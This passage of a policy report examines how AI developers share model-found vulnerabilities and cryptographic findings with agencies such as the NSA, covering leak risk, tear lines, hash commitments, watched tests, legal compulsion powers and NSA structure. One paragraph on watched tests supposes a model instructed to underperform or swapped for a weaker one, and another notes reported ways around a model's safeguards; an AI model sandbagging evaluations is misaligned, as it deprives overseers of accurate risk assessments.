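The more people learn a method, the more likely it is to reach operational work. Suppose that 20 testers learn one, and that each independently has an illustrative 5% chance per year of taking it there, by changing jobs or talking to a colleague. The chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With five testers, it is about 23%.

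The table extends the example to three years and adds two protections. One is a one-year cooling-off period, assumed to prevent all leaks that year before the risk returns to 5%. The other is a ban on rotation between testing and operational jobs, assumed to cut the yearly risk to 1% rather than zero because testers can still talk to colleagues.

| Chance that at least one tester carries the method over | 20 testers, 1 year | 20 testers, 3 years | 5 testers, 1 year | 5 testers, 3 years |
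|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further protection | 64% | 95% | 23% | 54% |
| One-year cooling-off period | 0% | 87% | 0% | 40% |
| Ban on rotation | 18% | 45% | 5% | 14% |

On these assumptions, a cooling-off period works very well for a flaw that is fixed within the year, but it does little to protect a method that stays useful for longer. Over three years, cutting the team to five helps more than making 20 testers wait a year, and combining a small team with a ban on rotation helps most.

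Each measure has a drawback. A small team may lack the specialists to test a model properly. A ban on rotation makes testing jobs less attractive to people with hacking skills, and it would be especially disruptive at the NSA, where staff can move between defence and offence. The team also has to include everyone who learns the method, not just those who run the tests. The TRAINS task force has evaluators from more than ten agencies, so 20 could be an underestimate.

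The calculation also assumes that testers move independently, which may not be true. If a manager could only move the whole team or nobody, the yearly risk would be 5% rather than 64%, but a move would give the operational unit 20 people who knew the method.

### Findings that expire and techniques that last

A temporary limit can still be useful. If network owners install a repair within six weeks, an exploit that reaches a hacking unit after six months will fail against most of its targets. But this depends on the repair being available, and nearly all the flaws found with Mythos Preview still lacked a full fix when Carlini and colleagues published. A cooling-off period for a specific flaw should therefore last until most users have installed the repair, not for a fixed number of weeks after the report.

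A limit can also make misuse harder. A tester who has lost access to the records must rebuild the exploit from memory, and a manager who wants to use it may have to invent another source for it. A colleague who objects can point to a written rule, and an inspector can treat a violation as misconduct rather than a difference of opinion. This gives honest staff a reason to refuse, though it won't stop an agency whose leaders decide to ignore the rule.

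Delay is worth much less for general techniques. The file-ranking method that Carlini and colleagues used does not depend on any particular flaw, so fixing FreeBSD does not make it obsolete. Other teams may eventually discover or publish the technique, and secrecy will then no longer matter, but the technique will still work. Weaknesses in encryption fall in between. Replacing the encryption protects future messages, but an agency that has recorded old ones may still be able to read them.

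Trade secret law gives the least protection to the knowledge that stays useful longest. In Redmond's case, the court distinguished PepsiCo's specific plans from the general skills that an employee is free to take to another job. The details of one FreeBSD flaw resemble the plans, but an evaluator's feel for how to direct a model towards promising code seems much more like a skill. An agency could reasonably refuse to bar its staff from using such a skill for the rest of their careers. A developer has the most control over this kind of technique before explaining it to anyone, while it can still withhold it.

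## Sharing conclusions about risk without sharing attack methods

If a developer never gives an agency the attack method, the agency's staff can't remember it, mention it to a colleague or take it to their next job. The developer still has to decide how much detail defenders need, because a warning that leaves out too much is no use to them.

The table sets out five levels of detail. Each includes the ones above it.

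| What the developer shares | What defenders can do | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| A risk exists | Bring forward upgrades they had already planned | A reason to start looking |
| Its severity | Decide whether to deal with it before other problems | A sense of how much effort the search is worth |
| The class of system affected | Find those systems on their networks and replace or disconnect them | A much smaller area to search |
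| The conditions for reproduction, such as versions and settings | Check their own machines, change the settings and watch for attempts | A way to pick targets, and much of what a skilled team needs to rebuild the attack |
| A working attack | Confirm the flaw and test whether a repair stops it | Immediate use against anyone who hasn't installed the repair |

The steps between these levels are uneven. A "class of system" might be as broad as web browsers, which is almost no help to an attacker, or as narrow as one library with a few thousand lines of code. AI has also made the middle levels riskier to share. Someone who learns which program contains a flaw can now have a model search it, using something like the file-ranking method that Carlini and colleagues described. A developer therefore needs to consider what a recipient such as the NSA could work out with a capable model.

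### Tear lines

Intelligence agencies have a similar problem when they want to warn people who lack security clearances. Their usual solution is the tear line, a mark in a classified report below which the author repeats the main conclusion without revealing its source. Recipients once tore the page there and passed on the bottom half. For example, the author might describe an intercepted call that revealed a plan to break into power companies, then advise the companies below the line to check a particular kind of remote login. A developer could write up a safety finding in the same way, with the attack method in a separate document that goes to very few people or to nobody.

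The text below the tear line is hard to write because useful advice has to hint at the weakness. The NSA and two other agencies named no algorithm in their 2 December warning about weaknesses in cryptography, but that same day Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, had a guess about what they meant.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) analyzed the NSA's accompanying advice to operators of sensitive government networks. The agency told them to look for several algorithms, including 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure many web connections. It did not list RSA, an older method, and suggested RSA or a larger curve as a stopgap. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Because the agencies had not mentioned a leap in quantum computing, Valsorda also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary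 computers.

The inference could be wrong. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not call those algorithms broken and had not approved any of them for such networks in the first place. But by 5 December the rumours were specific enough for Cook (2026), a consulting mathematician, to discuss in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* how strong 256-bit curves would be if the rumours were true.

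The missing detail also hurt defenders. Valsorda suggested RSA as a stopgap for systems that could not yet move to newer encryption. Soghoian recounts that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing, and that he advised people to assume RSA was affected too. A network owner who followed Valsorda might therefore have switched to an algorithm that Prince was telling people to leave. Once the NSA had issued its advice, withholding the class of algorithm probably confused defenders more than it hindered capable attackers.

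### Scores and thresholds

Britain's AI Security Institute published success rates for Mythos Preview without the commands the model had used. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles. In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished a simulated 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

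These figures help defenders plan. In February 2026, the institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. A company that reads NCSC advice based on such estimates may decide to install security updates within days instead of weeks, but it can't learn which flaw to fix from a success rate.

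Outsiders can partly check even a score if the testers publish the number of attempts. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88%. The apparent improvement on the 32-step attack could therefore be luck. The first completion of the second simulation is better evidence of progress.

Reporting only whether a model passed a threshold reveals less than reporting its score. This could work for Executive Order 14409, but the order's threshold for covered frontier models is classified, so a developer can't simply apply it and report the result. The government could give the benchmark to a few of the developer's staff with security clearances, who would run it and send back a yes or no. It would then have to trust the company's result or watch the test.

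### Tests that officials watch

In a watched test, the developer runs the model on its own machines while officials watch. The officials bring the target system so that the developer can't choose an easy or well-rehearsed case. They can hide a file on it and check afterwards whether the model retrieved the contents, without seeing how it did so. They leave with the result but no copy of the model or the test records.

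Arms control researchers have built equipment on this principle. Britain and Norway developed a device that checked a sealed container for weapons-grade plutonium and showed inspectors only a green or red light, so they didn't see measurements that might reveal a warhead's design.

Tests that officials only watch are easier to cheat on than tests they run themselves. A developer hoping for a low risk rating could substitute a weaker model or instruct the real one to underperform, and the officials might not notice. Watching also works better for confirming a known danger than for finding new ones, because officials have little chance to try things the developer hasn't thought of. Trying such things is a large part of the reason for government testing.

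### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody has a practical way to recover the file from its hash or make a different file that matches. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a bug report now and the report itself after the bug is fixed. Anyone can then hash the report and confirm that it existed, word for word, when the hash was published. The cryptographic fingerprint suggested earlier for flaws that an agency already holds is this kind of hash. If the text is short enough to guess, an attacker could hash likely sentences until one matched, so the author should first add a long random number to the file.

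Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes for flaws its models have found, and adds details when the repair period ends. To its knowledge, maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws it had disclosed. The findings had also received 733 public identifiers, 230 in the CVE catalogue of known flaws and 503 in advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, though some flaws have both.

The ledger partly addresses a complaint in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a blog post about the model's launch. Anthropic had announced thousands of serious flaws, but its 244-page technical document gave no count, severity breakdown or false-alarm rate. Outsiders can now look up the flaws that have identifiers. For the others, a hash proves only that a file existed. The flaw it describes could be trivial or imaginary, and outsiders can't check until Anthropic publishes the file.

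A commitment also provides limited evidence of misuse. If an agency used a flaw after receiving the developer's report, the hash could show when the developer knew about the flaw, but not where the agency learned of it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A similar, simple test can check a developer's claim that it can break a certain type of encryption. An official creates a new pair of keys, gives the developer the public key and keeps the private one. If the developer works out the private key, the official knows that the attack works but has learned nothing about how.

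A dishonest official could use this test to obtain a foreign ministry's private key by submitting the ministry's public key. A developer worried about offensive use should first ask the official to prove that they already hold the private key, for example by signing a message with it. The test also takes as many resources as the attack, which could be a lot if the attack is only just practical.

Proving that software has a flaw is more complicated. The prover has to show that some input makes a program do something forbidden, such as reveal protected memory, without disclosing the input. Provers usually translate every step of the program's run into equations and prove that they know a solution. *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green et al., 2023) does this for a simple processor used in embedded devices, with programs from a hacking competition. *Cheesecloth*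 (Cuéllar et al., 2023) proves known flaws in old versions of real software, including Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read the memory of web servers.

The number of equations grows with each step the program takes, and an ordinary processor takes billions of steps a second. Proving an attack therefore takes far more computing than running it. Cuéllar and colleagues reduced the computing needed partly by revealing some information about which parts of the program ran, which could give an attacker a hint. Proving an exploit that takes over an entire operating system, like the one for FreeBSD, would be a much larger job than what either team demonstrated. The method also needs an exact definition of the forbidden behaviour. Such a definition is feasible for a memory leak, but nobody has one for "this model could help an amateur build a weapon".

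Researchers have also used zero-knowledge proofs for a finding they did not want to publish in full. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush and colleagues (2026) reduced the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break elliptic-curve encryption. They published a proof that they had designed suitable quantum circuits, which let other researchers check the estimate without seeing the circuits.

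### A filter built from nuclear secrets

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has shared a conclusion in the other direction, with Anthropic. The company wanted to know whether its Claude models gave out dangerous nuclear information, but judging their answers requires secret information that the agency cannot share. Anthropic acknowledged that this made the risks hard for it to evaluate alone, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

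Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. The two then developed a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear conversations into harmless and concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, the developers tried the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, and the agency checked the results. This gave the company a filter it could run on real conversations without the government sharing its secrets.

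Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. In use, most of the conversations it flags could still be harmless. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were concerning, and the classifier misjudged 4% of both harmless and concerning conversations, it would flag about 40 harmless conversations for every concerning one. Anthropic reported good early results on real traffic and planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

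A developer could apply the same idea to a software flaw by giving defenders a detector instead of the exploit. Network owners would run the detector to find vulnerable machines. A hacking unit could also run it to choose targets, and a skilled analyst could reverse-engineer it to find the flaw. Keeping the detector on the developer's servers would hide how it works, but network owners would then have to let an AI company inspect their systems.

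### Publishing in full

Anthropic took the opposite approach with its November 2026 results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind NIST's main standards for resisting quantum computers. It showed the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) released its assessment the same day. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes the group as a new panel of 21 experts.

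The main result was a quantum algorithm that would outperform earlier attacks only on very large keys. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. It advised organisations to keep adopting the standards, choose the highest security level they could support, and combine schemes based on different mathematics. On 3 December, NIST said it had assessed the research and remained confident in the standards, as Soghoian notes.

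Publication prevented any one agency from having exclusive use of the results, but it also informed everyone else, including foreign agencies, and the panel expects someone to improve the attack soon. This did little harm here because nobody has a quantum computer that could run the attack. The case is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI could safely have published their separate discoveries about encryption already in use. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not release those methods.

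*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that a discovery was new and valid but would not identify the algorithms involved. His agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and described the threat as "the domain of national security". If he is right, the NSA and GCHQ are among the few organisations that could use the discovery, provided they have the method. Withholding the method from the public protects people from other attackers but does not limit an agency that already has it.

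Anthropic disclosed an earlier finding in stages. It found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had passed two rounds of expert review, and sent it to the designers in June 2026. They had weeks to check the mathematics before the coordinated publication, and the scheme was no longer under consideration 17 hours after publication, according to the industry newsletter qtonicquantum. Nobody relied on HAWK yet, so its designers could solve the problem by abandoning it.

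### Whether a bare conclusion is enough

A conclusion without a method is hard to check and may be hard to act on. Soghoian fears that the December warnings will push organisations into rushed upgrades that take down important systems. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts were still urging calm a day later. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. The public had to trust companies with products to sell and an agency that many cryptographers distrust.

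The details of an attack can go to whoever is able to fix the flaw. Under Project Glasswing, roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, got Mythos Preview first, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Microsoft can repair Windows without the NSA reading the exploit, and CISA can then tell power companies which update to install. This approach works less well when the maintainer is a volunteer with little time. It fails for abandoned software, whose users may need to know the conditions under which the flaw can be reproduced to protect themselves.

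Encryption has no single maintainer, but its users need less detail because the replacement already exists. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Cloudflare, backed the US government's call for a faster move to post-quantum encryption. Their engineers need to know which algorithms to replace first, but they can install the new ones without understanding the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, and the expense of doing so makes their warning more credible.

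An independent panel could examine an unpublished finding and report whether it is valid, what resources the attack requires and what it affects. A similar group, CIRG, had two weeks with the lattice results before publication. Panel members would promise to keep the method secret but remain free to discuss the rest. This would improve on the blanket secrecy that Soghoian describes, under which experts who speak risk losing access.

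CIRG also wants developers to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent attacking each one. Such a report helps attackers avoid hard targets, but it contains no working attack and gives defenders some evidence about which systems to trust.

The NSA has the strongest case for receiving an attack method when the flaw is in equipment built only for classified networks, because the agency is responsible for protecting those systems. For widely used software, the maintainers can usually fix the flaw without the agency's help. Until they do, the exploit is also most useful to a hacking unit.

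## Legal powers and pressure that can override voluntary limits

A developer can withhold an attack method, or share it under a use restriction, only as long as the government accepts those terms. Several statutes let officials compel a company to help, and officials can also put heavy pressure on it without invoking them. The procedures in the table below are fairly settled, but the column on reach is mostly argument because courts have barely considered how these laws apply to test results or to model weights, the trained numbers that someone with enough computing power could use to run their own copy of the model.

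| Power | What it compels, and from whom | Who approves | May the company speak? | Likely reach | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act priority orders | A company must accept a government order and fill it first | The President or a delegated agency | Usually, unless the contract is classified | Access to models; arguably weights | Yes, probably until 11 December |
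| Defense Production Act surveys | A company must answer questions and produce records | Usually the Commerce Department | Yes | Test results, probably | Yes, probably until 11 December |
| National security letters | A communications provider must hand over customer records | A senior FBI official | Not if the FBI certifies that disclosure would do harm | Neither weights nor results | Yes |
| Section 702 directives | A communications provider must help collect a foreign target's messages | The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, under a yearly court approval | Only in rough totals | Results that appear in a target's messages | Expired, but existing directives continue |
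| Invention secrecy orders | A patent applicant must keep an invention secret | The Commissioner for Patents, on a security agency's advice | Not about the invention | Attack methods in patent applications | Yes |
| Director of National Intelligence's access | Federal agencies must share intelligence they hold | Nobody, case by case | The company may never know | Arguably, results that CAISI holds | Yes |

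### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to a power to take a model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President can require a company to accept a federal contract and put it ahead of other work when the President considers this necessary or appropriate for national defence. The report also lists a required finding that the material is scarce and critical. The statute seems to require that finding only when the government controls a material's distribution across the civilian market, so an order for one agency's use might not need it.

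A priority order for something the company already sells, such as ordinary model access, would probably stand. An order for weights is harder to judge. A government lawyer would call weights a product, and the act covers products and their technical information. The developer's lawyer would cite Commerce Department rules that let a supplier reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. A developer that sells access but never weights could use the first rule, and could argue that its ban on hacking is a regular term under the second. Testing agreements weaken this defence a little, since a developer that keeps giving CAISI models with reduced safeguards can't easily say it never supplies such models.

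In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened to use the act to make the company remove its safeguards. The Pentagon chose a different measure, so whether the act can be used this way is still unsettled.

The act's survey power, which lets the government demand information about industry, is better suited to obtaining test results than model weights. President Biden used it in his October 2023 order on AI, which required companies training the largest models to report the results of their own attack tests to the Commerce Department. Critics objected that a law about defence production didn't authorise this requirement, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before any court had settled the question. The act restricts the disclosure of answers that companies submit in confidence, unless the President finds that withholding them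 would harm national defence. It has no clear rule on how another agency may use answers it has properly received.

Both powers may lapse soon. Most of the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A summary by the trade association ASA, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, lists the act among the provisions of a stopgap funding law whose short extensions mostly end on 11 December. The act still seemed to be in force in October, when the President turned to it to increase fuel production, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports. When the act lapsed in 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could carry out existing priority contracts but could not issue new ones until Congress renewed it. Another lapse would protect a developer from a new order while it lasted. A House bill, which left committee on a 41–0 vote, would renew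 the act for five years but allow priority orders only during a declared emergency or disaster.

### Surveillance and secrecy orders

The FBI uses national security letters to demand records in terrorism and counterintelligence investigations. Letters to communications providers cover who a customer is and whom they contacted, but not what they wrote. The FBI could not use one to obtain model weights or test results, but it could identify a researcher who had reported a flaw under a pseudonym, if it considered that person's identity relevant to an investigation. If the letter bars the provider from disclosing it, the provider may still consult a lawyer and can make the government justify the gag to a judge.

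Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government direct communications providers to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. After the surveillance court ruled that one company was not a provider under the law, Congress widened the definition in 2024 to include almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Read literally, the new definition covers a data centre that hosts AI models. The Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to the type of company in the court case, but a company could not easily enforce that promise.

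Even the wider law concerns a target's communications, so the government would need a strained reading to obtain model weights with it, but it might not need one to collect a bug report. If a researcher in Berlin emails a report to an American developer, and an agency is already targeting that researcher, the report may end up in a government database without the developer agreeing to anything. Campaigners want Congress to require a warrant before officials search this data, but as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out, the warrant would protect only Americans.

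Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, along with the wider definition. Directives already issued run until their expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), and the surveillance court can still hold a provider in contempt for ignoring one. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. It is less clear whether the government can serve a first directive on a company that had none in June. Officials could argue that the court's approval from March is still in force and supports new directives. The company could answer that the transition rule preserves only directives the government had already issued. As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill.

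The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications. If a security agency concludes that publishing one would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents orders the applicant to keep the invention secret for a year at a time. An applicant who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. The applicant can claim compensation, including for the government's use of the invention, which implies that an agency may use what it has stopped the inventor from publishing. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed such an order, at the NSA's request, on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. After protests, it withdrew the order within months. A developer can avoid the act by not applying for a patent, and the act doesn't cover a bug report sent to a software maintainer.

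By statute, the Director of National Intelligence has access to national intelligence that any federal agency collects, unless the President or another law provides otherwise. This access requires nothing from companies. The law defines national intelligence by its subject, not its source, and a record of how a model breaks into networks plainly bears on national security. CAISI might therefore struggle to argue that the record is exempt because it measures products with their makers' consent and doesn't collect intelligence. The exception for other laws may matter more than the definition, since the statutory confidentiality rule for CRADAs might keep such a record from the director. A memorandum would not. The current director, Jay Clayton, also leads the President's "Super Intelligence Task Force", VandeHei reports, so a request for AI test results would be unsurprising.

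Similarly, Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary order a telecommunications operator to maintain the technical means of handing over messages. A judicial commissioner must approve the order, and the operator may not reveal it without permission. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users in February 2025 after reportedly receiving such an order. But British agencies may not need to compel a company to give them access to a model. According to The Decoder, citing Axios, the intelligence services have access to Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute.

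### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The following January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the department that its AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, recounts what followed. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the "any lawful use" standard. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

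Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

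CCIA, an industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA's members have their own contracts to protect, but the uncertainty is real. "Supply-chain risk" usually suggests sabotage or foreign control, while this dispute began over what the seller would let the buyer do.

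In April, Axios reported that the NSA, which is part of the department, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview while the department argued in court that the company's tools threatened national security. This makes the designation look more like leverage against Anthropic than a judgement about its software, although officials could reasonably distrust a supplier's restrictions and still want its best model.

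The penalty also went well beyond the contract in dispute, because the department's restrictions cover defence contractors that use Claude for Pentagon work. The department could have let the contract end and bought from someone else. A developer thinking of refusing the NSA a term in a testing agreement has to consider that the same department could respond similarly.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

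Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put export controls on two Anthropic models: Mythos 5, which the company offered for cybersecurity research, and Fable 5, a public version with stronger safeguards. The controls don't strictly conflict with the order, because the disclaimer covers only one section and export controls have their own statute. Coleman (2026) writes in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that Anthropic effectively had to disable both models for every customer in the world. A likely reason is that US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and a company can't easily check each user's nationality.

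Amazon had reportedly told officials how a user could get around the safeguards. By the end of June, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with officials on protocols, and make Fable 5's filters block dangerous hacking requests more aggressively. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for some American organisations in Project Glasswing.

If Amazon was right, the government had a genuine safety reason to act, and the terms fit that reason. But all the commitments Coleman lists are Anthropic's, and none limits what officials may do with the security problems the company finds and discusses with them. With its newest models offline, Anthropic was in a weak position to ask for such a limit. A lawsuit would also have been difficult because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

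The controls also hurt the government. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, according to Defense One. An agency that relies on a company's model has some reason to want such disputes settled quickly, which gives the company a little leverage.

### The reported request to pause code-breaking research

On 6 December, VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The news alarmed the NSA, and the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused. He doesn't name the office that made the request or any legal authority for it. He also reports that the administration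 has rejected or pulled back several models, but doesn't identify them.

Two days later, the NSA disputed the claim that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). This response doesn't settle much, because an agency could ask for a pause in one line of research and still honestly deny slowing AI as a whole.

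Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, which is a sensible reason for a pause. But during a pause, the companies would stop learning which systems were weak, while the NSA could keep using what the companies had already told it.

A company can refuse a request that has no legal force, but the administration making the request also controls the company's export permissions and federal contracts. Ropes & Gray warned in June that companies that stayed out of the voluntary testing scheme might face informal pressure. If a company agrees to a private request, there may be no document for a court to review or Congress to ask about.

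### Who should decide what use is lawful

The argument for the government's position is that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the board of an AI company. Congress decides which kinds of surveillance and weapons are lawful, and courts enforce those decisions. On this view, a supplier that adds its own limits is making defence policy without being elected to do so. Suppliers' terms also differ, and a commander can't plan an operation around several sets of private rules or risk losing a tool halfway through. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) interprets the September ruling to mean that the court agreed the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

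This argument is persuasive against a company that wants to approve individual missions, but less so against terms both sides knew before signing, because the government can buy elsewhere. A June directive already encourages agencies to use a range of suppliers, according to Defense One. "Lawful" can also be a vague limit in practice, since agencies interpret some surveillance law in secret and Congress may take years to deal with a new technology.

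The argument is even weaker for safety findings. The Pentagon pays for a tool and can reasonably expect to decide how to use it. A developer usually has no duty to report a flaw and does so to get it fixed. If officials treat every lawful use of the report as permitted, the next developer may keep quiet, and elected officials will have to decide with less information.

Anyone who thinks elected officials should decide also has a reason to prefer formal orders to private pressure. Legislators can examine and change the legal basis for an order under a statute, but voters can't judge a private request if they never hear about it.

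### What a voluntary limit is still worth

No contract or memorandum can block a valid order. The Defense Production Act protects a company from damages when obeying an order makes it break another promise, so an order could also override a developer's assurances to an outside researcher.

A voluntary limit still changes what officials have to do. Without one, a tester can pass a report to a colleague in an operational unit without breaking any agreement. Officials who want to exceed a limit must get the developer's consent, break the agreement, or find a legal power that lets them override it. Most of the available powers are poorly suited to this, and none creates a general duty to submit models for testing, though some bills in Congress would. If officials find a suitable power, someone has to sign the order and state its legal basis, and an inspector general or a congressional committee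 can later ask to see it.

A company may also be able to challenge an order in court. A provider can challenge a Section 702 directive before the surveillance court, and the recipient of a national security letter can challenge it in an ordinary federal court. The chances of success vary a great deal. Anthropic's win in San Francisco suggests that judges will sometimes reject a national-security designation, but its loss in Washington suggests that they may defer to the department when a statute gives it broad enough authority.

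A testing agreement could make it harder for officials to skip the formal route. It could require any request beyond its terms to be in writing, name the legal power involved and go to the developer's general counsel. The general counsel would then tell any researcher concerned, unless the law forbade it. Officials could still telephone the chief executive, but the agreement would give the company a reason to ask whether the call was an order. If it wasn't, the company could refuse in writing.

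## Defence and attack inside one agency: the NSA

If a developer voluntarily gives the NSA a finding to help protect American networks, the agency's hackers may not need a legal order to get it. They work for the same director as the people who received it, and a colleague could pass it on. How easily that could happen depends on how the agency separates the two groups, which it has reorganised several times since 2013.

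In an October press release, the NSA (2026) describes its field as cryptology, which covers both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Its authority for the intelligence mission comes from Executive Order 12333, signed in 1981. For cybersecurity, a 1990 presidential directive makes the NSA's director responsible for protecting national security systems, the government networks that carry classified information or support military and intelligence work.

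The NSA's defensive and offensive missions conflict because friends and enemies now buy the same products. During the Cold War, the agency could break a Soviet-made cipher machine without making American messages less safe. Today a Chinese ministry and an American air base may use the same brand of router, so a flaw that lets the NSA into the ministry's network also leaves the base exposed until someone fixes it.

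For years, the NSA split attack and defence between two directorates. The Signals Intelligence Directorate intercepted communications and hacked foreign networks. The much smaller Information Assurance Directorate designed encryption for the government, tested commercial products and published security advice that any company could use. Each had its own head, who reported to the NSA's director.

### The 2013 proposals and the 2016 merger

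NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revived suspicions that the agency had weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard. After the leaks, President Obama asked five people, including the former White House counterterrorism adviser Richard Clarke and the former CIA deputy director Michael Morell, to review American surveillance. In December the group proposed moving the Information Assurance Directorate out of the NSA into a separate agency within the Defense Department, and having different people lead the NSA and Cyber Command.

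The group argued that hackers who find a way into a product may not want anyone to patch it. It also thought managers would tend to favour offence, because leaders notice the intelligence from a successful break-in but often have nothing to notice when defence works. A separate agency for defence might also win the trust of companies and academic experts more easily. The group accepted that people learn from doing both kinds of work, and wanted the two sides to keep sharing expertise after the split.

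The White House rejected separate leaders five days before it published the report, saying a single leader was the most effective arrangement. Obama's surveillance reforms the next month left the defensive directorate inside the NSA.

In February 2016 the agency did the opposite of what the group had proposed. Its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, announced a reorganisation called NSA21, which merged the two directorates into a single Directorate of Operations. Rogers had complained that the agency had built "walls of granite" between the two. He argued that attackers and defenders now worked on the same networks and technology, so a team tracking a foreign hacking group should be able to use what both sides knew. Many of the engineers who built the agency's tools went to a separate Capabilities Directorate.

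The defensive staff needed to talk openly with software companies, and critics worried that the companies would trust them less if they belonged to the same directorate as the hackers. Before the merger, if the two sides disagreed about a flaw, the head of information assurance could argue the case to the director. Afterwards, the head of operations was responsible for both missions and could settle the dispute without the director hearing about it.

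The Washington Post reported in January 2018 that the NSA was losing skilled employees, some of whom were unhappy with the reorganisation, though better pay elsewhere was also a major reason.

### The Cybersecurity Directorate and the AI Security Center

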